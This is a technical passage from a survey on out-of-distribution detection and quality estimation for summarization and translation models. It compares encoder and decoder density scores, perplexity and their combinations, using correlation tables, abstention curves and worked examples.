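Short outputs explain the encoder's lead well in question answering but poorly in translation. In question answering, the reference answers average 3 or 4 tokens and the questions about 13, so an average over the output should be much noisier than one over the source. Among the summarizers, the encoder's average lead is 0.08 for the email model, whose subject lines average 7 tokens, and about 0.02 for the debate model, whose topics average 13. It is practically zero for the BBC and movie-review models, whose summaries average 26 and 29. Four models with scores near the ceiling are weak evidence, but the lead shrinks as outputs get longer, as the length argument predicts. In translation, sources and outputs are both about as long as BBC summaries, so noise from short texts should affect both, yet the encoder leads by 0.15.

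The text used to fit the decoder's Gaussian could matter too. Ren and colleagues used human references. Vazhentsev and colleagues state that they average the decoder's states over generated tokens, but do not specify whether the training states come from references or from the model's own translations. Hofmann and colleagues, who appear to have used generated text, found almost no difference between input and output in English-French translation with plain MD. The output did better on five of their eight datasets and the input on three, by no more than 0.04 in any case.

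If the mBART tests also used generated text, that could explain why the decoder lacked the advantage it had in 2022, but it would not explain a deficit of 0.10 on audiobooks and Reddit comments, because Hofmann and colleagues found no comparable deficit.

The remaining possible explanation is the difference in models. mBART was pretrained on text in many languages before it learned to translate, whereas the other two teams trained small translation models from scratch on English-French pairs. Broad pretraining may give an encoder more detailed information about language and style, or it may make the decoder's last layer less sensitive to the source. None of the three teams tested both kinds of model, so both ideas are conjectures. The mBART results do show that training data matter within one architecture. The encoder's AUROC on French was 0.92 for the English-German model and 0.74 for the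 English-Russian model, although the encoder outperformed the decoder in both.

A small experiment could distinguish between the last two explanations. A researcher could fit the decoder's Gaussian for the same mBART model twice, once to references and once to generated translations, and score the same Reddit comments with each. If the decoder outperforms the encoder only when fitted to references, the fitting text is responsible. If it does worse than the encoder in both cases, the cause is probably the model itself.

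### Encoder and decoder with learned pooling

In 2026, Hofmann and colleagues added several detectors to the comparison, testing them all on the same PEGASUS summarizer and English-French translator. Deep SVDD learns a transformation that packs familiar embeddings into a small sphere, then measures how far a new one falls from the center. Deep SAD extends this method by also learning from background examples. AP-OOD uses learned token weights and can work with or without background examples. The table gives average AUROCs over four summarization datasets and eight translation datasets, including legal text.

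| Detector | Summarization, input | Summarization, output | Translation, input | Translation, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Without background text* | | | | |
| MD | 0.884 | 0.860 | 0.710 | 0.715 |
| Nearest neighbor | 0.804 | 0.885 | 0.710 | 0.744 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.916 | 0.883 | 0.697 | 0.692 |
| AP-OOD | 0.989 | 0.964 | 0.748 | 0.774 |
| *With background text* | | | | |
| RMD | 0.933 | 0.975 | 0.792 | 0.791 |
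| Binary logits | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.847 | 0.848 |
| Deep SAD | 0.997 | 0.992 | 0.864 | 0.719 |
| AP-OOD | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.883 | 0.875 |

These results don't support a fixed rule for choosing between the input and the output in either task. Six of the eight detectors perform better on the input in summarization, and four of the eight do in translation, often by negligible amounts. AP-OOD without background text performs better on the input in summarization and on the output in translation, the reverse of what Ren and colleagues concluded.

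The one large gap, for Deep SAD in translation, looks like a training problem. Its output score of 0.719 is close to the 0.692 that Deep SVDD achieved without background text, which suggests that training made little use of the extra examples. Every other detector with background text scored at least 0.79 on outputs.

In the summarization tests, AP-OOD missed an average of 5 percent of out-of-domain documents from the input side and 16 percent from the output side, with thresholds that let 95 percent of BBC articles pass.

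A further experiment suggests why learned pooling changes whether the input or the output scores higher. Hofmann and colleagues ran AP-OOD with equal weights for all tokens, and then with weights that depend on the token. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, equal weights gave an AUROC of 0.668 for the input and 0.777 for the output. With the same moderate degree of weighting on each side, the figures rose to 0.961 and 0.934. The input overtook the output because it gained almost twice as much.

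An article has many more tokens than its summary, so its distinctive parts may make up a smaller share of the average. This would explain why the input gains more.

Unlike inputs, outputs don't seem to have a few tokens that mark them as unfamiliar. When Hofmann and colleagues examined the weights on four generated texts, they found it hard to trace a text's unfamiliarity to any one token or small group of tokens.

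Two related experiments can't settle the comparison between input density and output density because each involves only one of them. Hofmann and colleagues ran their audio test on a classifier of machine sounds, which has no text decoder. The token-level method that Vazhentsev and colleagues introduced in 2025 is for decoder-only models, which have no separate encoder.

Where the encoder and decoder signals detect new domains about equally well, the encoder signal has the advantage that a system can use it to reject an unfamiliar article before generating a summary. For a batch of 32 inputs, Hofmann and colleagues measured 0.03 seconds for the PEGASUS encoder and 35 seconds for generation, although elsewhere they put the encoder's share of the running time at about 10 percent. By either figure, rejecting an article early saves at least nine tenths of the running time.

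## Correlation with output quality

In the summarization tests, both density scores detected chat dialogues almost perfectly, but the tests did not measure whether the summaries were good. Ren and colleagues therefore collected quality judgments for some of the same outputs and checked how well each score ranked them.

### Measuring quality

For summaries, Ren and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to read an article and rate its summary from 1 (poor) to 5 (great). They asked workers to consider whether the summary was informative, faithful to the article and fluent. The BBC-trained PEGASUS generated all 400 summaries from 100 texts in each of four datasets: XSum, CNN/DailyMail, Reddit TIFU and SAMSum. Three workers rated each summary, and the median rating was its quality score.

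The standard deviation among the three ratings was 0.7 to 0.9 points, depending on the dataset. Noise of this size lowers correlations, so even a perfect predictor of quality would have a tau well below 1.

ROUGE-1, an automatic measure, would have been cheaper than human ratings, but it works badly across datasets. It counts the words that a summary shares with a human-written reference, and the style of the references differs between datasets. XSum references are typically one sentence long, while CNN/DailyMail references have several sentences. The SAMSum summaries score higher on ROUGE-1 than the Reddit summaries (0.210 against 0.140), but the raters scored the Reddit summaries higher (2.25 points against 1.88).

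Ren and colleagues had no human ratings for translations, so they used BLEURT, a learned metric that compares a translation with a human reference and normally gives a score between 0 and 1. BLEURT agrees with human judges better than simple word overlap does, but its errors still affect every correlation below.

### Summaries

The table gives Kendall's tau between each score and the human ratings. Signs are reversed where necessary, so a positive value always means the score tends to give the right warning. "Support check" is the model that judges whether an article supports its summary. The last column pools all 400 summaries.

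| Score | XSum | CNN/DailyMail | Reddit TIFU | SAMSum | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input MD | 0.044 | −0.018 | −0.017 | 0.133 | 0.328 |
| Input RMD | 0.015 | −0.033 | 0.017 | 0.133 | 0.336 |
| Input logits | −0.022 | −0.061 | 0.028 | 0.106 | 0.233 |
| Output MD | 0.106 | −0.055 | 0.202 | 0.352 | 0.384 |
| Output RMD | 0.053 | 0.177 | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.385 |
| Output logits | 0.199 | −0.100 | 0.091 | 0.026 | 0.213 |
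| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.300 |
| Support check | 0.337 | 0.308 | 0.226 | 0.132 | 0.381 |

Within XSum, CNN/DailyMail and Reddit, input RMD has almost no relationship with quality. Knowing which of two BBC articles is more unusual by this score doesn't usefully predict which has the worse summary. Each article has only one summary, so the weak relationship isn't caused by the input score's inability to distinguish between summaries of the same article.

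The correlation between output RMD and output quality rises from 0.053 on XSum to 0.314 on SAMSum as the texts become less like the training data, while the correlation for perplexity falls from 0.256 to 0.068. This may be because summaries of familiar articles mostly fail in details, such as a wrong name, which hardly move the average of the decoder's states. A summary of a chat dialogue may fail as a whole, which would move the average much further. Ren and colleagues did not test this explanation.

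The other two density scores perform less consistently across datasets. Output MD does as well as output RMD on Reddit and SAMSum but has a slightly negative tau on CNN/DailyMail. The output logits are the best density score on XSum and among the worst on SAMSum.

The best domain detector is not necessarily the best predictor of quality. The binary logits were the best at detecting CNN and Daily Mail articles, but their pooled correlations with quality are the lowest in the table. They give newspaper articles and conversations similar scores, so they can't separate the fairly good summaries of newspaper articles from the mostly bad summaries of conversations.

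The support check was worse than chance at telling CNN and Daily Mail articles from BBC ones, but it had the highest tau on three of the four datasets. However, it requires running a separate model.

### How pooling raises the correlation

Input RMD has a pooled tau of 0.336, although its values within the four datasets average only 0.03. The pooled value can be higher because it also compares summaries from different datasets. With 100 summaries per dataset, these comparisons make up 60,000 of the 79,800 pairs, or 75 percent. Average quality differs a lot between the datasets, at 0.698 of the maximum rating for XSum, 0.624 for CNN/DailyMail, 0.450 for Reddit and 0.376 for SAMSum. A score that depended only on the dataset, and put the four in the right order, would therefore rank most of the 60,000 pairs correctly.

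The table gives an invented example of eight summaries, four of BBC articles and four of chat dialogues, each with a quality mark out of 10 and a density score.

| Source | Quality | Density score |
|---|---|---|
| BBC | 9 | 12 |
| BBC | 8 | 14 |
| BBC | 7 | 11 |
| BBC | 4 | 13 |
| Chat | 6 | 32 |
| Chat | 5 | 34 |
| Chat | 2 | 31 |
| Chat | 1 | 33 |

Within each source, the density score ranks three pairs correctly and three wrongly, so tau is 0 in both. In the 16 pairs across sources, the chat summary always has the higher density score and is the worse summary in 14. In the other two, the BBC summary with a mark of 4 is worse than the chat summary. Over all 28 pairs, the score ranks 20 correctly and 8 wrongly, which gives a pooled tau of 12/28, or 0.43. That is higher than any pooled value Ren and colleagues found for a single score, even though the density score gives no information about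 quality beyond which source a summary came from.

The same arithmetic can be run backwards on the real data. With four datasets of equal size,

$$\tau_{\text{pooled}} \approx 0.25\,\bar{\tau}_{\text{within}} + 0.75\,\tau_{\text{across}},$$

where $\bar{\tau}_{\text{within}}$ is the average of the four separate values. Solving for $\tau_{\text{across}}$ gives the figures below, which are approximate because many summaries have tied ratings.

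| Score | Average within datasets | Across datasets | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input RMD | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.336 |
| Output RMD | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.385 |
| Perplexity | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.300 |
| Support check | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.381 |

Input and output RMD rank summaries from different datasets about equally well. Output RMD does better when all datasets are pooled, and roughly four fifths of its advantage comes from pairs of summaries from the same dataset, which make up only a quarter of all pairs. The pooled column therefore understates the difference between the two scores for anyone whose texts all come from one source.

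A pooled tau is still a fair measure for a system that receives the same mix of texts, but few systems will receive equal numbers of BBC articles, newspaper articles, Reddit stories and chats. If 90 percent of the texts in the invented example came from the BBC and 10 percent from chats, only about 18 percent of pairs would combine a BBC text with a chat, and the pooled tau would drop from 0.43 to about 0.14.

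### How much 100 summaries can show

For two unrelated rankings of $n$ cases without ties, the standard error of tau is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(2n+5)}{9n(n-1)}},$$

which is about 0.07 when $n$ is 100. Values between about −0.13 and 0.13 are therefore compatible with no relationship at all. That range contains every input density result on XSum, CNN/DailyMail and Reddit, and the 0.133 for input MD and RMD on SAMSum is right at its edge. It also contains output RMD's result on XSum, but not its results on the other three datasets.

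Comparing two scores is harder, since both values have errors. If the errors are independent, the standard error of a difference is about 0.10. This is only a rough guide, because both scores rank the same summaries and their errors may not be independent. Output RMD leads input RMD by 0.21 on CNN/DailyMail, 0.20 on Reddit and 0.18 on SAMSum. Each lead is only about two standard errors, but their average is more than three of its own standard errors. This is reasonably good evidence that output RMD is better within out-of-domain datasets. On XSum, the lead of 0.04 could easily be due to chance.

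Perplexity does better than output RMD on XSum and worse on SAMSum, in both cases by slightly more than two standard errors. The two are practically tied on CNN/DailyMail, and the difference of 0.13 on Reddit is uncertain. The difference between the pooled values, 0.385 and 0.336, is also uncertain because their standard error is about 0.03.

These calculations account for the choice of summaries but not the choice of datasets, which strongly affects the pooled values. Four datasets can be ranked in only 24 ways, so a score unrelated to quality would rank them correctly about 4 percent of the time. Adding a fifth dataset that was unfamiliar but easy to summarize, such as short press releases, could lower the pooled tau of every density score.

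### Translations

The next table lists the ten translation test sets from best to worst average BLEURT, with the tau for each score. "Held-out" means in-domain sentences that the model did not see in training.

| Test set | Average BLEURT | Input RMD | Output RMD | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.781 | 0.197 | 0.135 | 0.389 |
| News 2014 | 0.731 | 0.091 | 0.049 | 0.337 |
| Held-out | 0.674 | 0.147 | 0.086 | 0.309 |
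| News comments 2015, test set | 0.671 | 0.115 | 0.095 | 0.375 |
| News comments 2015, development set | 0.664 | 0.049 | 0.044 | 0.352 |
| Medicine | 0.643 | 0.013 | −0.026 | 0.224 |
| Information technology | 0.588 | −0.060 | −0.056 | 0.225 |
| MTNT | 0.565 | 0.083 | 0.077 | 0.341 |
| Subtitles | 0.552 | 0.098 | 0.061 | 0.227 |
| Koran | 0.491 | −0.071 | −0.077 | 0.222 |
| Pooled | | 0.195 | 0.170 | 0.286 |

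Input RMD correlates with output quality more strongly than output RMD on nine of the ten sets, but the average difference is under 0.03 and both correlations are weak. Perplexity correlates more strongly than either on every set and in the pooled data, although it detected new domains poorly in this experiment.

Pooling the ten datasets strengthens the density scores' correlation with output quality, but not perplexity's. The correlation for input RMD rises from an average of 0.07 within the datasets to 0.195, while the correlation for perplexity falls slightly, from 0.30 to 0.286. If the datasets are equal in size, like the samples of 1,000 sentence pairs used for the BLEURT averages, then in about 90 percent of the pairs of examples in the pooled data, the two examples come from different datasets.

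The ten datasets can be ranked by how strongly a score flags them, using its AUROC and counting the held-out sentences as 0.5, and that ranking can be compared with the ranking by average BLEURT. Input RMD agrees with BLEURT on 39 of the 45 pairs of datasets, for a tau of 0.73, and output RMD has a tau of 0.69. Perplexity agrees on 22 of the 45, no better than chance. In this experiment, density was good at identifying which datasets the model translated badly, while perplexity was good at identifying badly translated sentences within a dataset.

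Perplexity also becomes less reliable outside the training domain, though less so than in summarization. Its tau is about 0.22 on medicine, information technology, subtitles and the Koran; MTNT is an exception at 0.341. When Ren and colleagues sorted the outputs by density score, they found that in both tasks perplexity's correlation with quality fell as the density score rose. A density score may therefore help an operator decide how far to trust perplexity, which is one reason to combine the two.

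Plain MD does much worse, with a pooled tau of 0.007 for the input and 0.083 for the output. Within individual datasets, tau is negative for both versions on eight of the ten, and it reaches −0.171 for input MD on law. A negative value means that sentences with more unusual embeddings tended to get better translations.

The negative values for MD remain unexplained. Sentence length is a possible cause, because short sentences tend to have higher MDs and might also be easier to translate. However, *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025), a study of length effects in uncertainty scores, found no significant correlation between output length and translation quality metrics. It did find mild correlations for XSum summaries, so length is more likely to distort the summarization results than the translation results.

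The external quality models improve only slightly on perplexity. COMET has a pooled tau of 0.336 and Prism 0.301. On held-out sentences, both do clearly worse than perplexity, at 0.184 against 0.309.

### Legal texts

The legal test set shows that a dataset's label is a poor substitute for its quality. Its sentences are out-of-domain by definition, but both RMD scores had AUROCs below 0.4, so legal sentences usually scored as more familiar than held-out sentences from the training source.

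Ren and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing the wording of the test sets with that of the training data. Of the distinct words in the legal sample, 48.8 percent also occur in the sample of training data, compared with 45.4 percent for held-out sentences and at most 40.7 percent for any other test set. When longer word sequences are also counted, the legal sample has the second-highest overlap, after the held-out sentences. WMT15's training data include proceedings of the European Parliament and United Nations documents, so the model had probably seen a lot of similar official prose.

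The model also translated legal text better than anything else. Its average BLEURT there was 0.781, against 0.674 for held-out sentences, and its BLEU score was 53.8, against 41.8. The low density scores on law count as a failure in a test of domain detection, but they were correct for an operator who wants to know which translations to show. Input RMD also had a higher tau within the legal set, 0.197, than within any other test set.

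Input RMD was a less reliable guide to quality on the 2014 news set. It ranked the set's sentences as less familiar than held-out in-domain ones about 80 percent of the time, yet their translations had a higher average BLEURT, at 0.731, and only a slightly lower BLEU, at 39.8. By either metric, an operator who rejected these sentences as unfamiliar would have discarded translations of about normal quality. Averages from different test sets are not strictly comparable, however, because the same model tends to score higher on a set with more literal reference translations.

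### Tests on newer models

Later tests of whether density correlates with output quality have mostly used decoder-only models. In these models, averaging the hidden states over the generated answer gives a counterpart to the output score, but not to the input score. Density has mostly been a poor predictor of quality in these tests.

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024) tested Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B on XSum, two translation datasets and four sets of questions. It uses the prediction rejection ratio instead of rank correlation, which it criticizes for not showing how much an operator would gain from a score. The ratio measures how much the average quality of the remaining outputs improves as the highest-scoring ones are removed. Random removal gives 0 and removal in the ideal order gives 1. Across seven bands of output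 length, the ratios were between −0.48 and 0.12 for MD, between −0.14 and 0.14 for RMD, and between 0.26 and 0.71 for the probability of the whole answer. The density scores were useful only on school mathematics problems, where MD and RMD had ratios between 0.29 and 0.39.

In 2025, Vazhentsev and colleagues found much the same with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on eleven datasets, including XSum, SAMSum and CNN/DailyMail. With averaged embeddings, MD, RMD and RDE had ratios near or below zero in most cases, with school mathematics again the exception. Their token-by-token distances worked better on every dataset except SAMSum, where the methods performed about equally. Fitting the Gaussian only to tokens from good answers improved the ratio by 0.2 to 0.3 on two question-answering datasets. This suggests that part of the problem is the choice of training answers, because a bad answer can look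 typical if many of them are bad.

Agnimo and colleagues (2026) tested twelve combinations of model and task, and MD and RMD were each among the five worst estimators in ten of them. One task, RAGTruth, has human labels that mark statements in an answer that the supplied text contradicts or doesn't support. The AUROC for detecting answers with such statements was 0.27 for MD and 0.29 for RMD, so faulty answers usually scored as more familiar than sound ones.

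Agnimo and colleagues suggest that a model's false answers need not look atypical, since they come from the same model as its true ones. That would explain an AUROC near 0.5, such as the 0.50 and 0.48 they found for short factual answers, but not one of 0.27. Length may explain the lower value. On RAGTruth, longer answers contained more unsupported statements, and token count alone gave an AUROC of 0.69. Longer answers also have less noisy averages, which should lower their MD. Together, these effects would give faulty answers low scores. The same pattern appears on questions about things that don't exist, where token count had an AUROC of 0.70 and MD 0.35. This explanation is an inference from the published averages, and testing it would require comparing MD among answers of equal length.

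These studies do not contradict the PEGASUS results. They fitted their Gaussians to the same datasets they tested on, so they measured how well density predicts quality within a domain. The closest match to this setup in the PEGASUS data is XSum, where output RMD had a tau of only 0.053. None of these results shows whether output density would predict quality better on unfamiliar text, as it did on SAMSum.

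The 2024 benchmark and Agnimo and colleagues also fitted MD to only about 1,000 examples per dataset, which is very few for embeddings of 4,096 or more dimensions. But RDE, which needs fewer examples because it works in fewer dimensions, still scored only 0.32 on RAGTruth, so a shortage of examples can't be the whole explanation.

Perplexity's advantage on familiar text doesn't hold reliably in newer models either. With Llama 3.1 on XSum, Vazhentsev and colleagues found that rejecting the summaries with the highest perplexity lowered the average quality of the rest, with a ratio of −0.384 when quality was measured by word overlap and −0.108 with a learned metric. *Are Generative Models Underconfident?* (2025) reports Pearson correlations between output probability and automatic quality scores of 0.111 for XSum summaries from a small decoder-only model and between 0.131 and 0.197 for English-German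 translation. These correlations are weak, although Pearson and tau use different scales.

*Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (2026) examined a signal other than density, the way a translation decoder distributes its attention over the source. In hallucinated translations, which have little connection to the source text, attention was more concentrated on a few source tokens than in sound translations (0.296 against 0.249 on the paper's measure). It also shifted less from one output token to the next (0.082 against 0.124), so the decoder tended to stay on the same few positions instead of moving through the source. The output embedding averages over all output tokens and discards their order, so it may lose much of this signal.

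## Simulated abstention

A rank correlation measures how well a score orders outputs, but an operator wants to know how much average quality improves when the system withholds the most suspicious outputs. To simulate this, researchers generate and grade every output, remove those with the worst warning scores, and average the quality of the rest.

### The quality-against-abstention curve

Ren and colleagues plot the average quality of the remaining outputs against the share removed. At an abstention rate of 20 percent, they remove the 20 percent of outputs with the highest density scores. Suppose a system produces five outputs, A to E, with quality marks of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, and density scores of 10, 40, 20, 30 and 50. The table compares removing outputs by density score with removing them in the ideal order, worst first.

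| Abstention rate | Left after removal by density | Average quality | Average quality, ideal order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | A, B, C, D, E | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 20% | A, B, C, D | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 40% | A, C, D | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| 60% | A, C | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 80% | A | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The density score rightly removes E first. It then removes B, the second-best output, and the average drops. The area under the curve summarizes the column in one number. Calculated as the average of the five heights, it is 0.72 for the density score and 0.76 for the ideal order. Removing outputs in random order would give 0.60 on average, so the density score achieves about three quarters of the possible improvement. That fraction is the prediction rejection ratio, which the later studies of decoder-only models use. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020), which applies the ratio to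 translation and speech recognition, notes that a system could also pass the rejected inputs to a person instead of leaving them unanswered.

### Density and perplexity alone

The next table gives the areas Ren and colleagues found for the BBC-trained PEGASUS summarizer and the English-French translator. The first column is based on the 400 human-rated summaries, with ratings divided by 5.

| Score | Summaries, human ratings | Summaries, ROUGE-1 | Translations, BLEURT |
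|---|---|---|---|
| Input MD | 0.464 | 0.208 | 0.583 |
| Input RMD | 0.466 | 0.214 | 0.623 |
| Input logits | 0.445 | 0.217 | 0.621 |
| Output MD | 0.469 | 0.219 | 0.601 |
| Output RMD | 0.474 | 0.221 | 0.618 |
| Output logits | 0.441 | 0.207 | 0.608 |
| Perplexity | 0.458 | 0.221 | 0.627 |
| Support check | 0.469 | 0.207 | – |
| COMET | – | – | 0.644 |
| Prism | – | – | 0.638 |

These areas are useful only for comparing scores with each other. If the curve ran to 100 percent abstention, random removal would give an area equal to the average quality, 0.537 for the human-rated summaries. Every area in that column is lower, even though the scores clearly beat chance, so the areas presumably cover only part of the abstention range.

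The differences are small. Averaged over abstention rates, output RMD leads perplexity by 0.016 on the human-rated summaries, roughly a tenth of a point on the five-point scale, and leads input RMD by half as much. There are no error bars, and the pooled rank correlations of the two density scores were already too close to separate with 400 summaries.

The choice of quality measure matters about as much as the choice of score. When quality is measured by ROUGE-1, perplexity ties with output RMD, and the support check drops from joint second place to joint last. *Can We Trust the Performance Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2024) questions more generally how researchers evaluate such scores in summarization.

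The mix of texts matters more. A filter that removed all the SAMSum chats and then all the Reddit stories, without using the summaries, would raise average quality from 0.54 to 0.59 at 25 percent abstention and to 0.66 at 50 percent. The measured benefit of a density score includes the effect of this kind of sorting, as the pooled correlations do.

In translation, perplexity is the best single score apart from the two external quality models, but its lead over input RMD is only 0.004. Perplexity is better at abstention rates below 65 percent, and input RMD is better above that. Few operators would withhold two translations out of three, so perplexity is better at the rates most would use.

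Ren and colleagues interpret the crossover as a sign that density is better at removing far-shifted text and perplexity at removing near-shifted text. This interpretation fits poorly with the order of removal. Input RMD gives its highest scores to sentences from the Koran, subtitles, information technology and Reddit, so it removes those first, at the low abstention rates where perplexity does better. The text that remains at high abstention rates more likely explains the crossover. Legal sentences have the lowest density scores and the best translations of any test set, so a density filter ends up keeping mostly legal text.

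### Adding density to perplexity

Ren and colleagues combine the scores in two ways. One is to convert each score to a percentile rank and add the ranks. If $R(x)$ is the position of case $x$ in a list of $N$ cases sorted from lowest to highest score, then

$$\mathrm{PR}(x) = \frac{R(x)}{N}\times 100, \qquad \mathrm{PR}_{\text{sum}}(x) = \mathrm{PR}_{\text{perplexity}}(x) + \mathrm{PR}_{\text{density}}(x).$$

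Ranks put the two scores on the same scale, which matters because an RMD can reach the hundreds while a perplexity is often below 10. Here are the five outputs again, with invented perplexity ranks.

| Output | Quality | Density rank | Perplexity rank | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| B | 0.8 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| C | 0.6 | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| D | 0.5 | 60 | 100 | 160 |
| E | 0.2 | 100 | 40 | 140 |

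Output E resembles the copyright notice, a useless sentence that the model produces with some confidence. At 40 percent abstention, the sum removes D and E, and the remaining outputs average 0.77, compared with 0.67 for density alone and 0.63 for perplexity alone. At 20 percent, the sum does worse than density alone because it removes D instead of E, leaving an average of 0.63 rather than 0.70.

The other method is a linear regression that predicts quality from perplexity and both density scores. Ren and colleagues train it on a random tenth of the data, with ROUGE-1 or BLEURT as the target.

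| Combination | Summaries, human ratings | Summaries, ROUGE-1 | Translations, BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity + input RMD | 0.468 | 0.222 | 0.647 |
| Perplexity + output RMD | 0.478 | 0.228 | 0.646 |
| Perplexity + both RMDs | 0.476 | 0.224 | 0.641 |
| Perplexity + input logits | 0.461 | 0.225 | 0.639 |
| Perplexity + output logits | 0.461 | 0.221 | 0.632 |
| Perplexity + both logits | 0.456 | 0.220 | 0.633 |
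| Linear regression | 0.481 | 0.229 | 0.645 |

The regression gives the best result for summaries. The sum with input RMD gives the best result for translations, slightly outperforming COMET, though using output RMD instead makes little difference. For summaries, the sum works better with output RMD, which also outperformed input RMD on its own.

In both tasks, combining perplexity with both RMDs by equally weighted ranks did worse than combining it with the better RMD alone. This is probably because two of the three ranks are then density ranks, which gives density two thirds of the weight. In translation, that leaves too little weight for perplexity, which is much more informative within any one test set. In summarization, it adds the input score, which is nearly uninformative within three of the four datasets. A regression can learn to give a weak score little weight, and it still performs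 well with both densities included.

Both copyright notices described earlier were among the three CNN/DailyMail summaries with the highest combined scores, the sum of perplexity and output RMD. As Ren and colleagues raised the abstention rate, the Reddit stories and chats were removed first, while almost all the BBC and CNN/DailyMail articles remained until the rate passed 30 percent. In translation, the Koran, MTNT and subtitle texts were removed first, and the legal and held-out sentences remained longest.

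### Ranking a live case

The simulation ranks each case against the complete set of test cases. A live system receives one case at a time, so it has to rank each new case against a stored collection, and the result depends on what that collection contains.

If the operator stores only in-domain cases, the average percentile rank of a new dataset is its AUROC times 100, because both measure how often a new case scores above an in-domain one. For output RMD, the average CNN or Daily Mail article would rank at 95.8 and the average chat at 99.8. In a pool like the one in the experiment, with four equally sized datasets that sort almost cleanly by familiarity, the averages would be nearer 38 for CNN and Daily Mail and 75 for the Reddit stories and chats together. Storing only in-domain cases would therefore rank articles from other news publishers almost as high as chat logs, and lose the gradation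 that made RMD attractive for selective generation.

The regression uses the scores themselves and avoids this problem, but it needs graded outputs. In the experiment, these came from a random split of the same data, so the regression could train on the shifts that appeared in the test. An operator who faces a new kind of text has no graded examples of it.

Both methods also lack the input score's ability to reject an article before generation, because perplexity can be computed only after the model has produced output.

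### Ambiguity and missing training data

Ren and colleagues borrow from research on classifiers to explain why the two scores should complement each other. They argue that perplexity reflects ambiguity or noise in the task, which more training data would not remove, while density reflects a lack of training data. Measuring both therefore accounts for more of a system's uncertainty.

If that were right, density should predict quality best where training data are scarce. In summarization, output RMD does become a better predictor as the texts become less familiar, while perplexity becomes a worse one. But in translation, the correlation between input RMD and quality is slightly negative within the Koran and information technology sets, two of the least familiar.

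For a sharper test of where the gain from combining scores comes from, the table gives Kendall's tau between each score and quality, first averaged over the separate datasets and then computed on all the data together. The combined scores are sums of perplexity and output RMD for summaries, and of perplexity and input RMD for translations.

| Score | Average within datasets | Pooled |
|---|---|---|
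| *Summaries* | | |
| Perplexity | 0.15 | 0.300 |
| Output RMD | 0.19 | 0.385 |
| Sum of ranks | 0.25 | 0.415 |
| *Translations* | | |
| Perplexity | 0.30 | 0.286 |
| Input RMD | 0.07 | 0.195 |
| Sum of ranks | 0.30 | 0.361 |

In translation, adding density to perplexity helps only when sentences from different datasets are compared. Within a single dataset it gives no improvement, and on the Koran and information technology sets the sum is worse than perplexity alone. Density helps because it indicates which dataset a sentence comes from, so an operator whose sentences all come from one source would gain nothing from it.

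The summarization results fit the explanation better. Within datasets, the sum of perplexity and output RMD does better than either alone, mainly because of the CNN and Daily Mail articles, where it reaches 0.350 against 0.186 for perplexity and 0.177 for output RMD. With 100 summaries, that result is only suggestive. On the Reddit stories and chats, output RMD alone does better than the sum, so equal weights are probably wrong there too. Shifting weight from perplexity to density as a text becomes less familiar would fit these results better.

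Ambiguity complicates the claim about perplexity because it can raise perplexity without lowering quality. If a sentence has two equally good translations, the model may give each a probability of one half, and either choice would be correct. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* similarly notes that a model's raw probabilities mix several kinds of uncertainty, and that uncertainty about wording is irrelevant when the meaning is the same. To predict translation quality as well as it does, perplexity must also respond to sentences that are hard for the model for other reasons, presumably including a shortage of training data.

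So the neat division between ambiguity and missing data explains part of the summarization results and little of the translation results.

### A filter that discards good translations

Darrin and colleagues tested abstention by fixing a detector's threshold, as an operator might, and filtering a stream of translations. They found that the remaining translations were often no better. They argue that a filter can detect a shift well and still discard good outputs and keep bad ones.

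Their benchmark, LOFTER, exposes translation models to two kinds of shift. In a language shift, the model receives a close relative of the language it knows, such as Catalan or Portuguese for a Spanish model and Afrikaans for a Dutch one. In a domain shift, the language stays the same but the text is parliamentary or medical. The models come from the Helsinki suite, a collection of small encoder-decoders that each translate one language pair. (LOFTER also has a dialogue part, but the filtering experiment covers only translation.)

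Darrin and colleagues set the threshold without out-of-domain examples, since an operator can't know in advance what will turn up. They chose it so that at least 80 percent of in-domain sentences pass. Their Mahalanobis baseline uses the encoder's last hidden layer without background correction, so it is a plain input density score. They did not test a decoder version of it.

The table shows how this baseline affected translation quality, measured by BLEU. The baseline removed about 20 percent of the in-domain sentences in every row.

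| Familiar text → new text | BLEU, familiar | BLEU, new | New text removed | Overall BLEU before | Change after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish → Portuguese | 59.6 | 15.4 | 74% | 44.9 | +9.1 |
| Spanish → Catalan | 59.6 | 15.7 | 51% | 50.3 | +3.3 |
| Dutch → Afrikaans | 62.4 | 23.8 | 55% | 55.2 | +3.2 |
| Spanish → parliamentary | 59.6 | 33.2 | 59% | 50.8 | +3.0 |
| Spanish → medical | 59.6 | 59.4 | 96% | 59.6 | +0.1 |
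| German news → parliamentary | 34.1 | 28.4 | 14% | 31.2 | −0.8 |
| German news → medical | 34.1 | 52.2 | 81% | 43.1 | −5.3 |

The language shifts are the easy case. Given the Catalan for "Happy New Year!", the Spanish model returned it unchanged, so a filter that removes such sentences is bound to help.

German medical text is the damaging case. The model translated it far better than the news it was supposed to be good at, and the filter threw out four fifths of it. As a detector the filter was excellent there, with an AUROC of 0.89. The arithmetic shows how good detection led to a worse result. There were 3,000 sentences of each kind. The filter kept about 2,400 news sentences, with an average BLEU of 33.85, and about 570 medical ones, with an average of 54.71, so the overall average was

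$$\frac{2400 \times 33.85 + 570 \times 54.71}{2970} \approx 37.9,$$

down from 43.1. Within each group, quality hardly moved. The medical translations that survived were slightly better than before and the news translations slightly worse. Almost the entire loss comes from the change in the mix.

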